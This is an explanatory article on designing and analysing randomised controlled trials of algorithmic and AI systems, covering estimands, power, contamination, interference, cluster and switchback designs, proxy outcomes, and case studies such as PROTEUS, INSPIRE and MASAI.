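# Randomised controlled trials of algorithmic systems: design, analysis and the obligations of researchers

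## What does a randomised trial show that an accuracy test cannot?

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers use chance to decide who receives an intervention and who receives something else for comparison, then follow both groups and compare their outcomes. Medical researchers rely on these trials to find out whether treatments work, and economists and education researchers use them too. More recently, researchers have begun to run them on algorithmic systems. This software, now mostly built with machine learning, does tasks such as reading scans, warning of sepsis, teaching arithmetic or ranking families for places in a support programme.

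Developers of these systems usually start with an accuracy test, which is cheaper than a trial. They set aside part of their stored data, run the finished model on it and count how often the model is right. A common summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. According to *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a 2026 review, the AUROC measures how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients, but not whether acting on its output helps them.

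*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) points out that developers may score a sepsis alarm on whether it predicts the onset of disease within the next hour, while the outcome that matters is whether the patient survives. For the alarm to save a life, a nurse has to notice and believe it, a treatment has to be available, and the ward must not have started that treatment already. A model could therefore be right about every patient without saving any of them. Staff who have experienced many false alarms may also respond differently to the next one. In a simulation, Chen and Oberst construct a case in which a more accurate model is associated with worse outcomes.

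*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) builds a programme for medical AI on this point. A tool is useful only if it changes what somebody does. That change is an intervention on the patient, so whether patients fare better with the tool than without it is a causal question. The paper's example is a model that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common. Doctors diagnose the disease with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about twenty times as much. Only patients who had both tests have a known diagnosis, so developers train and score the model on patients whose doctors already saw a reason to order the scan. If a hospital runs the model on this group alone, it may avoid some needless scans, but it will not find the people whom doctors overlook. If it runs the model on everyone with an electrocardiogram, it can no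 longer rely on the test score, because the disease is rarer in that group. For example, if the model detects 80% of cases and clears 80% of healthy people, 73% of its alarms are correct when 40% of patients have the disease, but only 17% are correct when 5% have it.

Joshi and colleagues accept that trials are expensive and want developers to do more before starting one. They recommend silent running, in which a hospital runs the model on live cases without showing anyone the output. In one silent run, the performance of a model for blocked kidneys in infants deteriorated, partly because the babies' ages and the image format differed from those in its training data. Silent running can catch that kind of failure, but it cannot measure the model's effect on patients' health because nobody acts on the output.

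### One pupil, two outcomes

Suppose a group of schools wants to know whether an AI mathematics tutor helps pupils pass an exam. Each pupil has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if she has the tutor and Y(0) if she does not, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a fail. The tutor's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because she sits the exam only once, either after using the tutor or without having used it.

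The average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all pupils is easier to estimate than the difference for any one pupil. It equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and researchers can estimate these two averages from different pupils, provided that each set is a fair sample of all pupils. If pupils chose their own group, the samples would not be fair, because the keen ones would sign up and more of them would have passed anyway. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) explains that random assignment makes people's existing characteristics, such as age or severity of illness, statistically independent of their group. The groups may still differ by chance in any single trial, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

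Suppose a trial randomly assigns 200 pupils to the tutor arm and 200 to an arm with ordinary lessons (an arm is one of the groups that a trial compares). In the tutor arm 120 pupils (60%) pass, compared with 100 (50%) in the other arm. The tutor's estimated average effect is to raise the pass rate by 10 percentage points.

The estimand is the exact quantity that this figure estimates. Here it is the difference in pass rates between offering these schools' pupils the tutor and giving them ordinary lessons. If the schools had compared the tutor with an extra hour from a human teacher, the estimand would have been different, and quite possibly the answer too.

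The 95% confidence interval around the 10 points runs from about 0.3 to 19.7. If researchers computed intervals this way across many trials, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This one barely excludes zero and is compatible with either a trivial benefit or a very large one.

The schools could have foreseen that by calculating the trial's power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. If the tutor raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%, a trial with 200 pupils per arm has only about a 52% chance of detecting the effect. Reaching the usual target of 80% power requires about 390 pupils per arm.

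Now suppose that 50 of the 200 pupils in the tutor arm never opened the program. Of the 150 who did, 99 (66%) passed, compared with 50% of pupils in the other arm. The pupils who opened the program were probably more diligent to begin with (only 21 of the 50 who ignored it passed), so the 16-point difference can't be attributed to the tutor alone. An intention-to-treat analysis compares all pupils as assigned, whether or not they used the tutor, and gives a difference of 10 points (60% against 50%). That is the effect of offering the tutor, which is what a school needs to know when deciding whether to buy it.

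Suppose the researchers had recorded ten unrelated outcomes and the tutor affected none of them. There would still be a 40% chance that at least one looked statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publish the protocol and analysis plan before they collect data, so that readers can tell a planned test from one picked because its result was significant. Many journals that publish field experiments require preregistration, but machine-learning conferences do not. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) proposes that these conferences at least require authors to declare whether they preregistered.

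Even a flawless trial of the tutor would not show how many pupils it helped and how many it harmed. A pass rate 10 percentage points higher with the tutor could mean that it enabled 10% of pupils to pass who would otherwise have failed and harmed none, or that it enabled 30% to pass and caused 20% to fail. Each arm's overall pass rate would be the same in both cases.

### Two systems that had tested well

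In 2017, Erping Long and colleagues introduced CC-Cruiser, a deep-learning system that diagnoses cataracts in children and recommends treatment. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, they trained it on 410 images of congenital cataracts and 476 of healthy eyes, then compared it with ophthalmologists at three levels of expertise on 50 difficult cases. CC-Cruiser found every cataract, while ophthalmologists at every level missed several and raised false alarms.

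Haotian Lin and colleagues then tested the system in a randomised trial, published in 2019. Between August 2017 and May 2018 they enrolled 350 children at five Chinese eye clinics, none with a definite cataract diagnosis or earlier eye surgery. They randomly assigned half the children to CC-Cruiser and half to senior consultants, and cataract experts who did not know the assignments made the reference diagnosis. CC-Cruiser diagnosed 87.4% of eyes correctly, compared with 99.1% for the consultants. The gap was wider for treatment choices, of which CC-Cruiser got 70.8% right and the consultants 96.7%, so the system was wrong almost nine times as often. CC-Cruiser was faster, taking 2.8 minutes per diagnosis compared with 8.5 for the consultants.

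The ranking may have flipped partly for a reason Genin and Grote give in their general criticism of image tests, which is that the doctor often lacks information she would have in a clinic, such as the patient's own account and the health record. They also object to the contest format, because a hospital would more likely use such a system as a second reader than as a replacement for the consultant. The trial's main outcome was still accuracy. Silent running could have exposed the system's errors without randomising anyone, and the comparison does not show whether the children ended up seeing better. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, a 2026 review, this is typical of research on AI in eye care, where there have been few randomised trials and most studies measure diagnostic accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

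The PROTEUS trial was closer to ordinary use. In stress echocardiography, a clinician compares ultrasound images of the heart at rest and under strain, then decides whether to refer the patient for angiography, an invasive test of the coronary arteries. EchoGo Pro, made by the British company Ultromics, analyses the same images and reports whether the probability of severe coronary disease is high or low. In an earlier study, clinicians who read stored scans with its help detected 10% more disease and reached an AUROC of 0.93.

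*PROTEUS Study* (Woodward, Bajre and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that randomly assigned each patient to a clinician who received the AI report or to one who did not. Ultromics analysed the scans in both arms but withheld the report in the control arm. Six months later, a committee that had seen neither the scan result nor the report judged whether each referral decision had been correct. The aim was to show non-inferiority, meaning that decisions with AI were at most slightly worse than decisions without it, and the team set the largest acceptable loss at 0.05 of AUROC. They registered the trial on 31 August 2021, before recruitment began, but had already recruited 1,941 people when they submitted the full protocol to a journal.

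Ross Upton and colleagues reported the results in 2024. Of 2,341 patients at 20 British centres, 2,213 completed follow-up. Clinicians referred 85 for angiography, and 61 of these had significant disease. Of the patients they did not refer, 41 had an acute coronary event or died within six months. The AUROC was 0.63 with AI and 0.55 without, a difference of 0.09 before rounding, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.39. The trial missed its target because the interval extended far below −0.05.

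Chen and Oberst list PROTEUS among recent "failed trials", but the result does not show that the AI made decisions worse. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that clinicians caught, was 9.1 points higher with AI, close to the gain in the earlier reading study, but the interval ran from −21.8 to 39.6 points. The data are about equally compatible with a serious harm and a large benefit. Much of this imprecision came from two wrong assumptions in the planning. Woodward and colleagues had assumed an AUROC of 0.95 in both arms and 12 patients without disease for each one with it, and had calculated that 1,534 participants would give 80% power. By the published counts the ratio was nearer 21 to one, and the AUROC was far below 0.95.

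The investigators also saw signs of a benefit at centres that perform few of these scans. This benefit may be real, but the protocol listed nine subgroup analyses, so it would not be surprising for one to look promising by chance. The system's maker sponsored the trial and was responsible for its design and analysis. Two of the leading investigators are founders and shareholders of the company, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *PROTEUS Trial suggests AI for heart scans may benefit decision making* (2024). The subgroup finding is a reason to run another trial at such centres, preferably led by a group independent of the company.

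### Biases that enter after the draw

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start of a trial, but problems can arise afterwards, and most of Genin and Grote's critique concerns this later stage. Doctors who know they are being compared with a machine may try harder than usual, which is known as the John Henry effect. Doctors also differ in skill, and the early trials of AI assistance often enrolled only four to eight of them. If the best happen to work with the AI, the result reflects their skill as well as the software. Short trials also distort the result, because they mostly cover the weeks when staff are still getting used to the system.

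The standard remedy for John Henry bias is blinding, which means keeping people from knowing which arm they are in. Blinding is awkward with software. Genin and Grote examine a colonoscopy trial by Pu Wang and colleagues, who compared a polyp detector with a sham version that drew alert boxes around bubbles, faeces and folds of the bowel wall. In both arms, a senior observer used a laser pointer to show the boxes to the operating doctor. Genin and Grote object that the sham deliberately distracted the control doctors, which made the real detector look better than it would have against doctors working without AI. The objection is strong if the estimand is the benefit of AI over ordinary colonoscopy, since no hospital would ordinarily install the sham. Genin and Grote suggest that a human in another room could generate the control alerts, with a third arm receiving no help.

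Patients can also drop out of the comparison unevenly. When Google Health installed an eye-disease detector in eleven Thai clinics, the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, many of which staff had taken in poor light, and the patients affected had to come back another day. This was not a randomised trial, but Genin and Grote argue that if it had been, analysing only the successful scans would have skewed the AI arm towards patients from well-equipped clinics, who were probably richer too. An intention-to-treat analysis would have included the patients whose scans were rejected.

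### Three roles for an algorithm

Genin and Grote discuss diagnostic tools, which they describe as causally upstream of treatment. A clinician sees the software's output and decides what to do with it. Other algorithms affect people in different ways, and trials of them have to be designed accordingly.

A tutoring program or a chatbot acts directly on the person who uses it. The pupil who uses the program also takes the exam used to judge it, so researchers can randomly assign individual pupils to use it or not and compare their results, much as they would in a drug trial.

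A decision support system such as EchoGo Pro advises clinicians, so it can help a patient only by changing what a clinician does. The trial therefore measures the clinician and the software together. It also has to account for the fact that one clinician sees many patients and may apply what she learns from the software to patients in the control arm. Chen and Oberst say that trials of such tools typically assign whole groups of decision-makers, for instance by hospital, although PROTEUS assigned patients.

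An allocation policy decides who gets something scarce. Suppose a city can pay for home visits to 100 families out of 1,000 and uses a model to rank them. Any benefit comes from the visits, and each family that the model moves into the top 100 displaces another. Even an accurate model can lead to a poor allocation, because it may identify the families at greatest risk without error while the visits do most for families at moderate risk. The city needs to know whether its 1,000 families fare better overall under this ranking than under another rule. Wilder and Zhou therefore argue that a trial should in principle assign whole populations to one rule or the other. However, the organisation that wants the answer often serves only one population, and methods that use a single population need additional assumptions.

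## Who or what should be randomised?

The unit of randomisation is whatever researchers randomly assign to an arm. In the tutoring example it was the pupil, but researchers can also randomise single decisions, clinicians or teachers, whole sites such as hospitals and schools, or periods of time. According to Wilder and Zhou, researchers can randomise individuals if the algorithm gives each person a separate diagnosis or recommendation, but they have to randomise several hospitals or schools if each one runs the algorithm for everybody and can't confine it to some people. In general, randomising larger units does more to stop what happens in one arm from affecting people in the other, but it gives a less precise answer for the same number of participants.

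### People and single decisions

A trial that randomises 1,000 patients makes 1,000 separate draws, so the arms are unlikely to differ much by chance. Randomising patients individually works well for a program that people use alone, but less well for decision support, because the same clinician usually treats patients in both arms.

Researchers can also randomise a still smaller unit, the individual decision. For example, the software can randomly show or withhold its advice each time a doctor opens an order form. Every doctor then contributes to both arms, so differences in skill largely cancel out, and a busy hospital produces thousands of units in a month. The method works for immediate outcomes, such as whether the doctor ordered a scan, but not for survival. A patient's stay may involve ten decisions with advice and ten without, and researchers could not tell which of them kept her alive.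 Randomising decisions also exposes every doctor to the tool.

### Contamination

Randomising patients can cause contamination, the exposure of people in the comparison arm to the system under test, when the same clinician treats patients in both arms. Suppose a doctor repeatedly sees an algorithm's recommendation against a strong antibiotic for a certain kind of patient. After a few weeks she stops prescribing it to such patients in either arm. Both arms improve, the difference between them shrinks, and the researchers may conclude that a useful tool has no effect. If she instead comes to depend on the tool and loses practice, her comparison patients do worse and the effect looks too large. Randomising clinicians rather than patients avoids both problems, as long as colleagues do not pass on what they learn.

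Participants can also contaminate a trial by using public AI tools on their own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this is likely in online studies because the tools are freely available. Suppose the AI tutor raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%, but 30% of pupils in the comparison arm get the same benefit from a public chatbot. The comparison arm's pass rate rises to 53%, and the difference between the arms falls from 10 points to 7. Reaching 80% power then takes about 790 pupils per arm instead of 390. Randomising whole schools would not help, because pupils at every school can use the chatbot.

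The guidelines recommend tracking what participants actually use, for instance with activity logs or screen recordings. Researchers should keep the intention-to-treat comparison as the main analysis and separately estimate the effect on people who complied with their assignment. But whether 7 points is the wrong answer depends on the estimand. It is correct for a school whose pupils already use chatbots at home, because it measures what the tutor would add. A researcher comparing AI tutoring with no AI needs the 10-point estimate.

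### Interference through shared staff

Interference occurs when one participant's assignment affects another participant's outcome. It can bias a trial even if nobody in the comparison arm encounters the algorithm, because participants in different arms may compete for the same staff.

Suppose a health service has 1,000 frail patients and enough nurses for 200 home visits. Without visits, 20% of the patients would end up in hospital, and every five visits prevent one admission. Researchers randomise 500 patients to an arm in which an algorithm flags those at high risk and 500 to ordinary care. The same nurses serve both arms. Suppose the flags are useless, in that a visit to a flagged patient prevents no more admissions than any other visit. The nurses still respond to the flags and make 150 of their 200 visits in the algorithm arm.

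| | Patients | Visits | Admissions prevented | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm arm | 500 | 150 | 30 | 70 (14%) |
| Comparison arm | 500 | 50 | 10 | 90 (18%) |
| Ordinary care for all | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 160 (16%) |
| Algorithm for all | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 160 (16%) |

The trial shows a 4-percentage-point reduction in admissions, yet adopting the algorithm for everyone would leave admissions unchanged. Half of the apparent benefit comes from the comparison patients, who got fewer visits than they would have without the trial. The same mechanism exaggerates real benefits. If each visit to a flagged patient prevented 0.3 admissions instead of 0.2, the trial would show a 7-point reduction, but full adoption would reduce admissions by only 2 points.

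The researchers could avoid the bias by reserving 100 visits for each arm or randomising clinics that have separate nurses. A fixed budget creates the same dependence between people whom a model ranks for help.

Limited staff can also make an effect look too small. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) studies programmes such as Keheala, which supports tuberculosis patients in Kenya. Patients confirm by phone each day that they have taken their medicine, and a supporter contacts those who do not confirm. If researchers enrol more patients without hiring more supporters, patients wait longer and the programme helps each of them less. In the paper's queueing model, statistical power therefore rises and then falls as the trial grows, although larger trials usually have more power.

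Boutilier and colleagues also cite a trial of a support programme for heart attack survivors that found no effect on whether patients took their medicine. A later analysis found that lapsed patients were more likely to resume treatment when staff reached them quickly. Nobody randomised the waiting times, so those patients may have differed in other ways, but slow service is a plausible reason for the null result. Boutilier and colleagues want researchers to plan staffing together with the number of participants and to report the level of service participants received.

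### Interference through shared data

On online platforms, the arms can affect each other through shared training data. In an A/B test, as randomised experiments are called in industry, a platform might give some users recommendations from a new algorithm and others recommendations from the old one. Both algorithms keep learning from what users click on. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a new algorithm whose users engage more with recently published content. Their clicks enter the shared data, so the old algorithm learns from them too. It may then recommend recent content better than it would have on its own, and the test would understate the new algorithm's advantage.

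Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias and confirm that it affects real estimates, using data from a large test on a global recommender system. One remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own arm. With an even split, however, each algorithm learns from half the data it would have after launch, so the test compares weaker versions of both. Brennan and colleagues also simulated assigning clusters of users and dividing the content along with the users. All three designs reduced the bias somewhat, but each created new problems.

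*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the arms as they are but changing how the algorithms are trained. Data pooled from both arms differ from what either algorithm would generate alone. A separate model therefore estimates how likely each record is to appear in each arm's data, and each algorithm is trained with more weight on records typical of its own arm. A hospital would face the same problem if it retrained a model mid-trial on records from both arms.

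### Clinicians and sites

A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole groups, such as all patients of one clinician or one hospital, to the same arm. Assigning by clinician stops a doctor from treating comparison patients differently because of what she has learned from the tool. Assigning by site also stops the tool from affecting comparison patients when colleagues talk to each other, patients see several doctors or nurses serve a whole ward.

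The price is precision, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. They often live in the same area, and she treats them all in her own way. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the outcomes of two patients of the same clinician, and let m be the number of patients she sees. If outcomes have variance σ² and are independent, the average over her patients has variance σ²/m. Correlation adds a covariance of ρσ² for every pair of patients, and the variance of the average becomes (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The last factor is the design effect:

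design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the number of independent patients who would provide the same information. Suppose a trial has 100 clinicians with 90 patients each, and ρ is only 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89, so the 9,000 patients provide as much information as about 4,760 independent patients.

Adding patients per clinician helps little. If each of the 100 clinicians saw 900 patients, the trial's 90,000 patients would provide as much information as about 9,010 independent patients, and adding more could never raise that figure above 10,000. Recruiting more clinicians is better. If 200 clinicians saw 45 patients each, the original 9,000 patients would provide as much information as 6,250 independent patients.

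A hospital has far more patients than a single clinician does, so the design effect is usually larger when researchers randomise sites than when they randomise clinicians. With few sites, the better ones may also end up in the same arm by chance, as could happen with the handful of doctors in the early trials that Genin and Grote criticise. Researchers can reduce this risk by pairing similar sites and randomising within each pair.

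### The INSPIRE trials

The INSPIRE trials randomised hospitals in this way to test software that advises doctors on antibiotics. Doctors often give pneumonia patients extended-spectrum antibiotics before laboratory results arrive, in case the bacteria resist standard drugs. About half of patients admitted with pneumonia receive these drugs unnecessarily, according to *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024). Even brief use can raise a patient's risk of acquiring resistant bacteria.

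The team used the records of 199,903 pneumonia patients at HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital system in the United States, to build models that predict resistance from more than 50 variables. When a doctor outside intensive care ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic for a patient whose estimated risk of a resistant infection was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard one. The doctor could accept the advice with one click or override it.

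Seventy-nine of the 138 eligible hospitals declined to take part. The researchers paired similar hospitals among the other 59 by past antibiotic use, clinical practice and mix of patients, then randomly assigned 29 to the prompts and 30 to routine practice. They treated hospitals that shared clinicians under one antibiotic programme as a single unit, so that no doctor would work in both arms. The software estimated risks in every hospital but displayed prompts only in the 29, so it ran silently in the comparison arm.

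The main outcome was the number of days of extended-spectrum treatment per 1,000 patient-days during the first three days in hospital. Two such drugs on one day counted as two days of treatment. Because hospitals differ even after matching, the team compared changes from an 18-month baseline to a 15-month intervention period, which ran from April 2019 to June 2020 and included 44,780 patients. The rate fell from 613.9 to 428.5 in the hospitals with prompts and from 633.0 to 615.2 in the others. After accounting for clustering, the researchers estimated a relative reduction of 28.4% (95% confidence interval 22.2% to 34.1%). Length of stay and time to intensive care transfer did not differ significantly between the arms.

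Only 591 of the 4,718 patients whose doctors saw a prompt (12.5%) were switched to a standard drug. The larger change was in which drug doctors chose first. In the hospitals with prompts, they chose an extended-spectrum drug first for 26.1% of patients, compared with 35.5% in the other hospitals. At the higher rate, about 2,150 more patients would have been prescribed one first, and these patients needed no prompt. The doctors had apparently changed their habits. If the researchers had randomised patients instead of hospitals, the same doctors would probably have applied those habits in both arms, and the trial could have missed most of the effect.

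The prompts may not have caused all of this change, because the hospitals that used them also received extra education, monthly coaching calls and reports on prescribing. Gohil and colleagues argue that the prompts played a prominent role, since education and feedback usually work more slowly. That is plausible, but the trial would have needed a third arm, with education and feedback alone, to separate their effect from that of the prompts. It estimated the effect of the whole package in hospitals that volunteered.

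The team repeated the design for other infections. In the same 59 hospitals, *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection* (2024) found a 17.4% reduction among 127,403 patients. Two later trials, each in 92 hospitals, found larger reductions of 28% in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue Infection* (2025) and 35% in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (2025). The abdominal paper concludes that the prompts did not increase transfers to intensive care. That conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because the estimated hazard of transfer was 10% higher with the prompts, with a 90% confidence interval from 1% lower to 23% higher.

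A 2025 analysis, reported in CIDRAP News' *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*, found that 65% to 84% of the early reductions persisted after the third day. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) found reductions of 17% to 27% among 36,861 cancer patients in the four trials. Doctors may be more reluctant to use standard drugs for these patients.

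### Periods of time

Researchers with few sites can randomise time as well. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the system and the sites adopt it in random order until all of them have it. Hospitals often find this easier to accept than a trial in which half of them go without, and technicians can install the software at one site at a time. The difficulty is that the system is in use mostly in the later months, so any drift in outcomes can look like an effect. Suppose four hospitals adopt a useless system one by one while deaths fall everywhere for some other reason:

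| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | off | on | on | on | on |
| Hospital B | off | off | on | on | on |
| Hospital C | off | off | off | on | on |
| Hospital D | off | off | off | off | on |
| Death rate in all four | 10% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 6% |

The average death rate is 9% across the "off" months and 7% across the "on" months, so a simple comparison makes the system appear to reduce the death rate by 2 percentage points. Analysts therefore compare hospitals within the same month, which gives the correct answer of zero. This adjustment assumes that deaths would have followed the same trend in every hospital. If there is an influenza outbreak only in hospitals A and B in month 3, the system will appear to have caused harm. The usual statistical models also assume that the system has its full effect from the first month, and they can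 give very inaccurate estimates if staff take several months to learn to use it.

Drift of this kind occurred during INSPIRE's pneumonia trial. New national guidelines favouring standard antibiotics came out in October 2019, and COVID-19 arrived in the last four months of the trial. Both events affected both arms at the same time, so the comparison remained fair. In a stepped-wedge version, hospitals adopting the prompts after October would have had both the new guidelines and the prompts, and the researchers would have relied on a statistical model to separate their effects.

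In a switchback trial, researchers randomly assign each day or week at a site to have the system "on" or "off". All the nurses in the earlier example would then work with the algorithm at the same time, and no patients would lose visits to another arm. One site may be enough. The main danger is carryover between periods. Patients admitted in an "on" week may still be in hospital during an "off" week, and doctors remember what they learned from the tool. Researchers can discard the data from just after each switch, but they then have less to analyse.

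Drift is a problem here too if there are few periods. Suppose researchers randomly pick four of eight weeks to be "on". In 34 of the 70 possible schedules, at least three of the four fall in the same half of the trial, so a steady trend could be mistaken for an effect. Randomising within pairs of neighbouring weeks prevents this. Shorter periods also help against drift, but they make carryover worse.

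*Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) compares six designs on samples of public data with simulated interference. Shekhar and Howard scored each design on criteria including bias, precision, carryover and cost, then chose the design whose worst-case score was best. This was randomising users on one advertising dataset, switchbacks on one recommendation dataset and clusters on another. They set the weights for the criteria themselves, and other weights could change which designs are chosen. To use their method, a team has to list the kinds of interference it cannot rule out before it picks a design.

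## Which outcomes show whether people are better off?

A trial that randomises the right units can still mislead if researchers measure the wrong outcome. This mistake is easy to make with software, which records its own use automatically. A messaging service logs how long people listen, and a hospital system logs which alerts doctors answer and how many notes they write. These figures cost almost nothing to collect and cover every participant. To find out whether people became healthier or learned more, researchers have to interview or test them, sometimes years later.

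A proxy outcome is an easily recorded quantity used in place of the benefit that matters. Wilder and Zhou observe that machine-learning researchers often choose whatever the platform already records. Health projects, for example, may report engagement with messages because effects on health are harder to trace. Wilder and Zhou want authors to state what evidence connects such a measure to participants' welfare and to consider paying for better data where that evidence is weak.

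### From output to welfare

An algorithm's benefit depends on a chain of events. Suppose an algorithm chooses when a service phones pregnant women with recorded health advice. To benefit, a woman has to listen and go to a check-up because of the advice, and the midwife has to find a problem that can be treated. The phone system records only whether she listened, as in an Indian maternal health programme described in a later section.

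Listening may be a poor substitute for health as an outcome, even if the two go together. Suppose 400 of 1,000 women listen to health calls, and 60% of them attend a check-up, compared with 40% of the 600 who don't listen, so 480 women attend in total. A new algorithm then raises the number of listeners to 600. If the new listeners became as likely to attend as the old ones, attendance would rise to 520. But the calls may have no effect on attendance, and the original listeners may simply have been the women who already cared most about check-ups. Attendance would then stay at 480 however many women listened.

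Researchers therefore need to know whether attendance rose when something made women listen more, and by how much, not just whether women who listen more also attend more. The best evidence comes from earlier randomised trials that measured both listening and attendance. Researchers also need to rule out effects that don't act through listening, the proxy. If the service pays for its calls by cutting nurses' visits, women could listen more and end up less healthy.

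Researchers at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) examined evidence of this kind to find out whether cancer screening trials could count late-stage cancers instead of waiting for deaths. *Cancer Screening metrics* (2024) reports that the answer depended on the type of cancer. In lung and ovarian trials, screening reduced late-stage cancers and deaths by similar amounts, but in colorectal and prostate trials the two appeared only weakly related. IARC describes the relationship as close for breast cancer, although deaths fell much less than late-stage diagnoses did. The evidence for calling it close is weak, since there were only six breast trials and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.26 to 0.96.

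### When the system optimises the measure

Listening time may be a reasonable sign of interest as long as nobody is trying to increase it. An algorithm trained to increase it may do so in ways unrelated to health, such as calling at hours when people put the phone down without hanging up. A minute of recorded listening is then weaker evidence of interest in the algorithm arm than in the comparison arm.

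A system can also inflate a measure that its developers never trained it on. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI may raise scores through superficial fluency or length, and that researchers may test only the part of a task that AI makes easier. Suppose trainee doctors write case reports with or without a chatbot, and examiners give marks for clear prose. The chatbot will probably raise the marks even if the diagnoses are no better. Examiners could mark the diagnosis separately, or test the trainees on new cases.

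Even a respected proxy can be hard to judge. During colonoscopy, doctors remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and a standard measure of quality is the share of patients in whom they find at least one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial with 685 patients in which detection software raised this share from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. Past evidence that careful doctors prevent more cancer may not apply to software that mostly finds additional small growths, and the trial did not measure how many patients later developed cancer.

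### When the system changes what gets counted

Many outcomes are recorded only if someone looks for them. If a system makes doctors look harder in one arm of a trial, the recorded outcomes can differ between arms even when the patients' health does not, an effect called differential detection.

Suppose each arm of a sepsis alarm trial has 1,000 patients, including 60 with severe sepsis and 40 with a mild form that would clear up anyway. Under ordinary care, doctors diagnose all the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones. The alarm leads doctors to order more blood tests, and they diagnose all 100 cases, but the 30 extra diagnoses save no lives.

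| | Ordinary care | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 100 |
| Patients diagnosed | 70 | 100 |
| Deaths | 18 | 18 |
| Deaths as a share of diagnosed patients | 26% | 18% |
| Deaths as a share of all patients in the arm | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The alarm adds mild cases to the diagnosed group, so if researchers compare only diagnosed patients, it seems to cut the death rate by almost a third. Blinding the people who assess outcomes would not help, because they would still receive more test results from one arm. Researchers can avoid the error by counting deaths among everyone they randomised, or by giving patients in both arms the same tests on the same schedule.

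### The MASAI trial

Differential detection is a particular problem in screening, where the purpose of a new system is to find more disease. MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening so far, tested an AI system for reading mammograms in Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design and early results.

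Two radiologists normally read each Swedish mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. After a radiographer took the images, a computer randomly assigned each woman to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI arm, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more, but radiologists decided whom to recall for further tests. The radiologists knew which arm each woman was in, but the women and the radiographers did not.

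*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
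|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI arm did 44% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false positives.

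The 76 extra cancers do not by themselves show that any woman was better off. As IARC explains, some cancers are fatal no matter when doctors find them, and others are curable even at a late stage. Screening also detects some cancers that would never have caused symptoms, which is called overdiagnosis, and women then undergo treatment they did not need. In a British trial, a blood test for many kinds of cancer raised the detection rate fourfold, according to Clinical Lab Products' *NHS cancer screening trial shows reduction*. Yet NHS-Galleri, the trial's own website, reports no difference in the main outcome, the combined number of stage 3 and stage 4 cancers, although there were fewer at stage 4.

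Hernström and colleagues point to the kinds of cancer that MASAI's radiologists found. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and low-grade in situ cancers did not increase. This is encouraging, but one would also expect small tumours that have not spread if the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. Among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100.

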